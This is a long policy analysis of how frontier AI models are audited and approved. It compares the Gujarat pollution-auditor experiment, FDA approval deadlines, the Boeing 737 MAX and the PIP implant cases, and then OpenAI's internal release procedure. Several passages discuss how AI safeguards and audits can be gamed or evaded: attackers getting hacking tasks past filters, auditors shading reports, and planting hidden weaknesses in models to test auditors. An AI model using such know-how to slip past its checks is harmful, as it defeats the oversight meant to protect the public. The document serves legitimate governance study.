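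Suppose an AAL-2 auditor repeats a developer's attack tests and finds that 15 per cent of hacking tasks get past the filter, not the 5 per cent the developer reported. The auditor has settled the factual question, but the developer's executives, or a regulator with the power to object, must still decide whether 15 per cent is tolerable. Under a scheme like MIL-STD-882E, someone more senior might have to make that decision because of the higher figure, but the AALs have no such rule.

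An auditor could still have considerable influence. Insurers might charge more after a bad report, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from the companies they buy AI from. They also want auditors to treat a company's unjustified refusal of access as evidence against it, as financial auditors do. That would stop a developer from getting a clean report simply by withholding the worst evidence.

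To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Someone answerable to voters would therefore have a say in what auditors must check, unlike in ordinary certification, where the accreditation bodies at the top of the chain evaluate one another.

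Brundage and colleagues want all frontier AI audited to at least AAL-1 and the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They don't specify when a company should move to a higher level or who could require it to. IEC 61508 settles the equivalent question before the assessment starts, with a table that sets the assessor's minimum independence. A developer that chooses its own assurance level could pick the cheapest audit for its most dangerous model.

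## Experiments and statistical studies of inspectors and approval agencies

Critics of outside auditing expect auditors to go easy on a developer that chooses and pays them. The best test of this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed who chose and paid factories' pollution auditors and then had the pollution measured again. A statistical study of supplier factories also examines payment, but with a weaker design, and studies of US drug approvals examine the pressure of deadlines. None of these studies tested AI auditors, so how far they apply depends on how similar AI auditing is to the work they covered.

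### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The formal safeguards appeared strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report.

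Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

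The economists worked with the regulator on an experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
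3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's reading for each pollutant, divided it by the normal spread of the colleges' readings, and averaged the results. An auditor whose readings matched the colleges' exactly scored zero.

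Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check their work. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it. They put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Auditors had apparently made up figures that would pass without looking suspiciously low.

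The colleges found that about 56 per cent of readings at these plants met the limits across eight air and water pollutants, while the auditors reported about 85 per cent. The difference of 29 percentage points is the rate of false passes. The reform reduced it by 23 points, or about 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they audited plants in the reformed system. They had the same staff and skills under both, so the reform must have worked by changing their incentives rather than by attracting better auditors.

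### What happened to emissions

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants in the reformed group polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, almost entirely because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

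The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power less than 10 per cent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70 per cent of the time when they found more than ten times the limit. The regulator tolerated far more pollution than the law allowed, and plants adjusted their emissions accordingly.

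Honest AI audits would have the same weakness if nobody acted on bad results. A developer that expects to release its system regardless of what the auditor finds has little reason to fix a problem before the audit, unless customers, insurers or courts will penalize it.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements, because every plant in the reformed group received all three. Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure depended on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still taken a bribe. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have continued to attract business. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of the measurements.

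The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed for those plants at the new year could also have caused the jump.

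Proposals to charge AI developers a levy and have a public body assign their auditors would copy the first two parts of the reform. If a legislature left out the repeat measurements and the bonus, it could not count on a fall in false passes close to 80 per cent.

The experiment also weakens Fathom's argument that the threat of losing a licence would keep verifiers strict. False passes were common in Gujarat even though the regulator could already decertify auditors. Such a threat does little to deter false passes if nobody repeats the auditor's work.

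The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They followed it for only two years and warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They suggest that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year in more complex industries, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would suit frontier AI, where a new auditor could spend months learning how a developer trains and monitors its models.

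### Who pays for a factory audit

Global brands often require their supplier factories to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety, and they rely on private auditors to check. The brand, the factory or the factory's agent may pay for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

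The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, and allowed for factors such as the year, the size of the audit team and how many times the company had already audited the factory. Auditors recorded 8 per cent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

That difference is small compared with Gujarat's false passes, but the study measured something narrower. Every audit came from the same company, so a factory that switched to a more lenient competitor would not appear in the data. Nobody repeated the inspections, so Short and colleagues know how many violations the auditors reported but not how many there were. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that they did not base this on a factory's record. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the factories that paid were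 simply better run at the time. Random assignment would have ruled that out.

The number of violations recorded also varied with the make-up of the audit team. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before recorded 4 per cent fewer violations. Compared with all-male teams, mixed-gender teams recorded about 7 per cent more and all-female teams about 6 per cent more. Teams recorded roughly one more violation for every seven additional training courses their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no clear difference. These results are somewhat more convincing than the one about payment, because the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability.

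An outside team that tests every new model from one developer knows the systems well but, like a returning factory auditor, might keep looking where it found problems last time or become friendly with the staff. Replacing one or two testers for each release would bring in new ideas without losing what the others have learned. Short and colleagues similarly recommend rotating individual auditors.

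The payment result suggests that large customers, such as banks or hospitals, might get franker reports if they commissioned AI audits themselves. But a customer's payment does not guarantee a good audit, and a certificate can be badly wrong even about visible dangers. In 2012 a factory in Pakistan burned down, killing hundreds of workers, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which clearly violated the standard, trapped some of the victims. A dangerous ability in an AI model can be harder to find than a locked door, because it may appear only after weeks of testing.

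### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Reviewers can also make mistakes because they have too little time. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before sale, and the agency commits to deadlines in return. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on reviewing new drugs that year, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

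In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn published a study of drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline. They counted how many later received a "black box" warning, a prominent label about a severe danger, or left the market for safety reasons. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*, the FDA pointed out errors in the study's data and responded that its own records showed no statistically significant difference between these drugs and others.

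Carpenter published a correction in July. He admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had missed many more. The gap became smaller in relative terms but did not disappear:

| Version of the analysis | Safety problems, drugs approved just before a deadline | Safety problems, other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
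| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% | 5% |
| Corrected, with data extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The corrected analysis covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others. Only about 13 of the first group and 11 of the second had safety problems, so four or five missing warnings can change the result considerably.

Carpenter returned to the question with a longer sample in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which looked at when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs with a six-month deadline that were still under review, approval in the sixth month was about eight times as likely as in the fourth and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

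The researchers then compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, how new the treatment was and how experienced the company was. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. One possible cause, suggested by data from the FDA's advisory committees, is that hurried reviewers give too little attention to the last steps, such as writing the label and planning how to manage known risks.

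An alternative explanation is that doubtful drugs take longer to review and so are approved near the deadline more often. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues compared the drugs with others that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before the deadlines existed, and still found more safety problems among those approved near the deadline. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs and that the data contained clear errors. After correcting both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his agency's reputation was at stake in the dispute, as was Carpenter's.

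There is strong evidence that deadlines make approvals bunch together, but it is unclear whether the hurried approvals were more dangerous. The bunching alone is relevant to the proposed US deadline for CAISI's evaluations. The FDA risked losing fees if it was late, but the drug stayed off the market until the agency decided. A developer would not have to wait for a late CAISI evaluation, so CAISI's staff would have an even stronger reason to finish something on time, perhaps by dropping the slowest tests.

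Researchers could look for similar bunching in AI evaluations, but the consequences would be harder to study. For drugs, they can use the FDA's warnings and withdrawals to identify approvals that went wrong, even if they disagree about some cases. For AI, they would need a reliable record of serious incidents, which is one reason to build the federal database that CSIS recommends.

### Could anyone check an AI auditor in the same way?

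The Gujarat reform depended on a second inspector being able to measure the same chimney by the same method and compare the result with a fixed limit. Some AI tests come close. For example, a second team with the same model, tasks and settings could repeat Anthropic's 250 attempts to get Mythos 5 to exploit Firefox. If the attempts are independent, random variation should rarely move the result by more than about six percentage points. A much larger difference between the two results would suggest that someone had made a mistake, changed the set-up or invented the figure.

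Tests of safeguards are harder to repeat, because the result depends on the skill of the attackers. Suppose an auditor gets 15 per cent of hacking tasks past a filter and a second team gets 5 per cent. Under the Gujarat formula, the gap would count as the auditor's error and might reduce the auditor's pay, even though the auditor was more skilled. Auditors would soon learn to report whatever they expected an average team to find.

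A public body could instead pay for individual findings that someone else can confirm. If an auditor reports an attack that works, a second team can try the same attack. But if the auditor reports that no attack worked, a second team that also fails hasn't shown that no attack would work. False alarms are therefore easier to catch than false reassurance, which leads to unsafe systems being accepted.

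Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that might help, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A public body could apply this to AI by adding a hidden weakness to some copies of a model and giving them to auditors. Because it would know which copies had the weakness, it could reward the auditors who found it and retrain or drop those who missed it. The method would be a weaker test of whether auditors can find dangers that nobody had thought to plant.

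Duflo and colleagues could count false passes in Gujarat because the law set a limit for every pollutant. Most frontier AI tests have no such limit, so better measurement would not settle what counts as a pass. China's numerical pass marks for chatbots are closer to the Gujarat case, although someone must still judge each answer.

The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder to compare auditors and test reforms. If, hypothetically, five companies each released four major models a year, there would be 20 audits. Repeating 20 per cent of them, as in Gujarat, would mean only four checks a year, too few to compare auditors reliably. If researchers tested a reform on two companies and not the other three, they could easily mistake differences between the companies for effects of the reform. But with so few audits, a government could repeat part of every one.

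## What happened when aviation and medicine shared out the decision

The Gujarat experiment tested routine inspections of factories that were already running. The decision to release an AI model is more like the decision to allow a dangerous new product to go on sale. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and medical devices have made such decisions for decades and have divided the work with manufacturers and private certifiers in very different ways.

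### Medicines: the company tests and the government decides

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it at its own expense, and the FDA judges the results. Nobody may sell the drug until the agency approves it. Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Ezell call this "approval regulation" in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The term means that a government licence depends at least partly on a minimum number of experiments.

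In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, examined whether the FDA's methods would suit AI. It reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 experts. The institute looked mainly at software in the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, Class III, but drugs go through similar steps:

1. The company agrees a protocol with the FDA, a plan that fixes how it will test the product.
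2. The company shows that the product is safe enough to try on people. If it can't, the trials do not start.
3. The company runs the trials and submits the results. The FDA can demand the underlying data, including patients' data, and inspect the company's processes.
4. The FDA approves the product or keeps it off the market. The company has to prove that the product is safe and works, so inconclusive evidence counts against it.
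5. After approval, the company must report failures and injuries to a central registry.

The protocol limits what a company can do with disappointing results. Suppose a heart drug does not reduce deaths, but the patients who took it happened to spend fewer nights in hospital. If the company could choose its measure of success afterwards, it would choose nights in hospital. This is much harder if the protocol already specifies deaths as the measure. Frontier AI developers have more freedom, because they set their own acceptance criteria even under the EU's code of practice.

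The FDA also lets patient representatives take part in the approval process, although the agency makes the decision. This gives some of the people who will bear the risk a formal advisory role, which most AI laws don't give to the people an AI system could harm.

Drug companies have a strong reason to cooperate with the FDA, because they earn nothing from a drug until the agency approves it. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where large technology firms can budget for fines each year. The FDA still approves some dangerous drugs, and researchers disagree about whether rushed reviews are partly to blame.

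The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that foundation models (general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4) are at least as complex as Class III medical devices and could pose equally severe risks. It recommended that governments require developers to get approval, including a third-party audit, before releasing such a model. Regulators would examine the most important safety evidence themselves. High-risk products built on the model would need a second approval.

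The FDA judges a drug for a particular use, but a general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, so two approvals help. One regulator could check the model itself for dangers that do not depend on any particular product, such as help with making weapons, and a medical regulator could decide whether a product built on it can safely diagnose skin cancer.

To fund and staff this work, the institute wanted AI regulators to have funding comparable to that of other safety regulators, partly from fees on large developers. It noted that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority has more than 1,000 staff and its nuclear regulator about 700. It also acknowledged that high compliance costs could protect large companies from smaller rivals, and that the FDA sometimes has to rely on industry for expertise in new fields. Aircraft regulators rely on industry much more.

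### Aircraft: the manufacturer's staff act for the regulator

Aircraft made in the United States need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before anyone can sell or use them. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing still paid its "authorized representatives", but they acted for the FAA when they confirmed that a design met the agency's rules.

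*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) explains that the FAA has delegated work for more than 50 years and that authorities in other countries also delegate. They do so because regulators have limited staff and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety.

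In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, this work included the plans that covered MCAS, new flight-control software.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. The software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

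People at Boeing had known about parts of this danger for years. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance was based on pilots reacting within four seconds. Four of the authorized representatives knew of the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

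In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Another asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, yet Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the more powerful version until after the first crash.

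The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the EU and Canada had done so.

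Democratic staff wrote the House report, but a non-partisan investigation supports its main points. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation arrangements did not give the company's representatives enough independence. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The rules did not always require the representatives to pass on what they knew.

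In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorized representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". A representative who held up the MAX would have delayed an aircraft that Boeing badly wanted to sell against a rival from Airbus. Programme managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

Moving all the work inside the FAA would not necessarily have prevented the crashes, because the agency's own staff faced pressure too. The committee found cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including one over the MAX's rudder cables. An official's right to refuse approval offers little protection if a superior can overrule the refusal to please the manufacturer.

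### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. Manufacturers can still do certification work for the FAA, but the act limits what the agency may delegate and gives it more control over the people who do the work:

- The FAA may not delegate the certification of a "novel or unusual design feature" of critical components, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.
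- The FAA must directly approve the manufacturer's employees who act for it, and must appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* also lists an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and its fitness to do delegated work.
- Putting undue pressure on these employees is now unlawful, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

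The first of these rules would have helped with MCAS only if the FAA had recognised MCAS as new, which Boeing's staff had planned to avoid. A regulator therefore needs enough information to decide for itself what counts as novel. The act also has a section on disclosing safety-critical information. The EU's code of practice for AI has a weakness similar to the old system's, because a developer can skip external evaluation if it decides for itself that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

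A company can influence safety tests even when the regulator runs them. The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the simulator tests the FAA used to study pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure before letting the MAX fly again. A government tester who relies on a developer's engineers to set up an AI model could face the same problem.

A short-staffed AI agency may still want to delegate work to a developer's employees. If it does, the MAX case suggests that those employees should at least have a legal duty to report safety concerns directly to the agency. That duty would have covered the ten-second simulator test, which Boeing was not required to share.

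### Breast implants: a certifier chosen by the manufacturer

In the EU, manufacturers of riskier medical devices choose and pay a notified body to assess them before sale. No government agency comparable to the FDA approves most devices. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Under the procedure PIP used, the notified body had to examine the implant's design and audit the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design.

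TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP became insolvent, so some of the thousands of women who had received the implants sought compensation from the certifier instead.

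One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the wrong silicone by checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim, and a third asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records. The law allowed them to do so but left them some discretion. However, a notified body with evidence of a possible breach had to take all necessary steps to deal with it.

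This gave certifiers an incentive to check very little, because they were then unlikely to find evidence that would oblige them to check further. If PIP could prepare for every visit and nobody checked its purchases, TÜV Rheinland was unlikely to find anything suspicious.

The Court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who will use the device, even though the manufacturer is the customer. But it left the question of whether a negligent notified body must compensate them to national law. In *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected the answer to vary between member states.

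The rules on inspections had begun to change before the judgment. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits, which had no established practice at the time. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months after the judgment, made these audits compulsory at least once every five years and required the auditors to test samples, but manufacturers still choose their notified bodies.

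The Ada Lovelace Institute considers third-party evaluation consistently better than self-assessment, but a third party certified the implant maker PIP and patients still received the wrong silicone. The certifier had assessed PIP's procedures without checking what went into the implants. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by testing the model a developer supplies without checking that customers get the same one. Unannounced tests of the public product would help, much as surprise measurements by engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

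### Public or private auditors in nine industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing systems in *Public vs Private Bodies* to work out who should audit advanced AI. Eight were American and one was the EU's system for large online platforms. The researchers split an audit into three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and asked who carried out each.

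The researchers expected governments to do more where an audit was "critical", meaning that the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, checking a company's claims was costly, or the auditor had to see sensitive information. They also considered market concentration, the specialist skills auditors needed and how much public attention the risks attracted. They rated each factor as low, medium or high, using rough proxies such as the length of technical standards, auditors' salaries and the number of news search results.

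The table gives the average rating across these factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). It also shows roughly how many full-time staff the public body uses for auditing, and how many it would need if the industry were as big as the US generative AI industry in 2024 (about $25 billion).

| Industry | Average rating | Public auditing staff | Staff for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.7 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
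| Aviation | 2.4 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.3 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.0 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.9 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.9 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.4 | Under 30 | Under 30 |

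Public bodies were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence while the government supervised the auditors. Checking a radio is fairly standardised, there are too many models for officials to test them all, and a faulty radio does limited harm.

Advanced AI scored between 1.7 and 2.9, which could place it near either securities or nuclear plants. Stein and colleagues recommended dividing the work by type of audit. Public bodies, or auditors they appoint, should directly handle tests for the most serious risks, especially where testers need access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information. Private firms could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks, under public supervision. The researchers thought a country like the United States might need hundreds of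 public auditors.

This division makes sense for work such as finding ways past a filter against biological weapons, where the findings could help an attacker. But the study is weak evidence that the division would make AI safer. Stein and colleagues state that they did not measure how well any of the nine systems worked or establish what caused the differences. They assumed that a system works better when its auditors suit the industry's risks.

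The 737 MAX also shows that a broad label can mislead. The study counts aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, and aviation does have a large public staff, but Boeing employees had taken on most of the certification tasks for that aircraft. The staffing estimates are equally rough, ranging from under 30 to 2,000 for an industry of the same size. The study also leaves out enforcement, so it does not settle whether the public body that judges an AI model should also be able to stop its release.

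### How well do these industries compare with AI?

Aircraft engineers can learn from decades of accident reports, and their products change slowly. The 737 MAX was the twelfth variant of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. A drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials and for years afterwards. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Fable 5 after about three months. A ten-month review like the FDA's would have run until April 2027, after at least two newer versions were ready.

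Carpenter and Ezell also think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define and the harm it might do is deeply uncertain. A drug trial can compare deaths in two groups of patients, but no trial can show how often criminals will misuse a model over the next five years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the US government's handling of models in 2026, arguing that nobody knows what would make a model safe enough to release.

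These differences make it difficult to borrow numbers such as aviation's limit on catastrophic failures, but they matter less for the lessons of the MAX and PIP. Engineers already understood that a sensor can fail, and anyone who read PIP's invoices could have seen that it was buying the wrong silicone. In both cases, the people responsible for protecting the public lacked information that the manufacturer had. That could easily happen with AI, where the developer also holds most of the evidence and outsiders have less experience of what to ask for.

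Supporters of approval can also reply that governments began to regulate drugs long before they had modern trials or much reliable data. The first US federal drug law, in 1906, dealt mainly with labels. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* describes how, ten years later, officials tested Clark Stanley's "snake oil" liniment, found it was mostly mineral oil, and fined him $20. From 1938 companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the government did not object in time. Congress did not require the FDA's explicit approval, or evidence that the drug worked, until 1962.

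On this view, requiring approval produced much of the knowledge that critics think must exist before approval can be required. A company that needs a licence has to find out whether its product is safe, and so do its rivals. The AI Now Institute applies this argument to AI, comparing the unreliability and secrecy of today's systems with medicine before companies had to produce evidence.

This history is a good argument against waiting until the science is settled before acting. It gives less support to starting with full approval, because the United States took 56 years to move from regulating drug labels to requiring approval. An AI regulator could follow the same order much faster, starting with compulsory disclosure and agreed test protocols, then adding a power to object. But a very dangerous model could arrive before the last step is in place.

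AI also lacks a good equivalent of early drug trials, which test a new drug on a few people before millions take it. Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos looks similar and could reveal accidents and unexpected behaviour. But vetted organisations that defend software are unlikely to use the model as criminals would, so a safe preview is weak evidence about misuse after a public launch.

### Why the cases cannot show how often approval fails

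Investigators established how many people died in the 737 MAX crashes and who had known what. Nobody can list the crashes that were avoided because an FAA engineer rejected a design. If an approval system prevented 99 disasters and missed one, the public record would mostly cover the one it missed.

Overall safety statistics do not show how well certification worked. The House committee noted that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers' staff did much of the certification work. Certification may deserve some of the credit, but so may pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. The figure also leaves out the Lion Air crash because the airline was foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

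The harm from unnecessary caution is even harder to see. When a patient dies while the Food and Drug Administration is reviewing a useful drug, the records attribute the death to the disease. Similarly, if a hospital suffered a cyberattack because its defenders were waiting for a better AI model that was still under review, the records would show the attack but not the delay. An AI regulator could make it easier to compare the harms and benefits of review later by recording every model it delays or refuses, how long each review takes, and which dangers developers fix because of it.

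## How AI companies decide for themselves

In California, New York and, for frontier models, the EU, an AI developer can launch once it is satisfied with its own evidence, whereas a drug company must wait for FDA approval. The developer's internal procedure therefore determines who accepts the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish policies on this and can rewrite them at any time, although California can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

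### Who signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a "Critical" one creates a danger with no precedent. According to OpenAI, a new model goes through these steps:

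1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. They have chosen in advance the scores that suggest the model has reached a level, and they put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can conclude that the model has or has not reached a level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as trials with human experts or outside testers.
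3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, the residual risk and the weaknesses of the evidence.
4. The group recommends deployment, more tests or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the residual risk and launch.
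6. The company's Board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The advisory group has little power of its own. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can make decisions without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

A safety group that can only advise stops fewer dangerous models than one with a veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the group misses 30 per cent of dangerous models, and that the chief executive overrules one in five of its objections, whether or not they are right. The company then releases 44 per cent of dangerous models, because it releases the 30 per cent the group missed and a fifth of the 70 per cent it caught. If the group had a veto, the figure would be 30 per cent. The overrides also allow the release of a fifth of the safe models that the group wrongly objected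 to. A chief executive who could tell good objections from bad ones would do better, and one who was anxious to launch before a rival might do worse.

The Board's role is less clear. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described a Board committee with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". The framework published two months later gives this committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand information, and gives the Board the power to reverse a decision. Neither the committee nor the Board has to consent before a launch, so a release can go ahead if the directors hear about a problem too late or don't ask.

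It is also somewhat unclear who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than that of the Preparedness Framework, which deals with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The document refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes that judgement, so the same people decide under both frameworks.

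The newer document sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, although the EU's code of practice calls for measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release. The public document is only a summary, so the full version that OpenAI must give the AI Office may include tiers for manipulation.

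### How the framework worked for Astra

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches a Critical level, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

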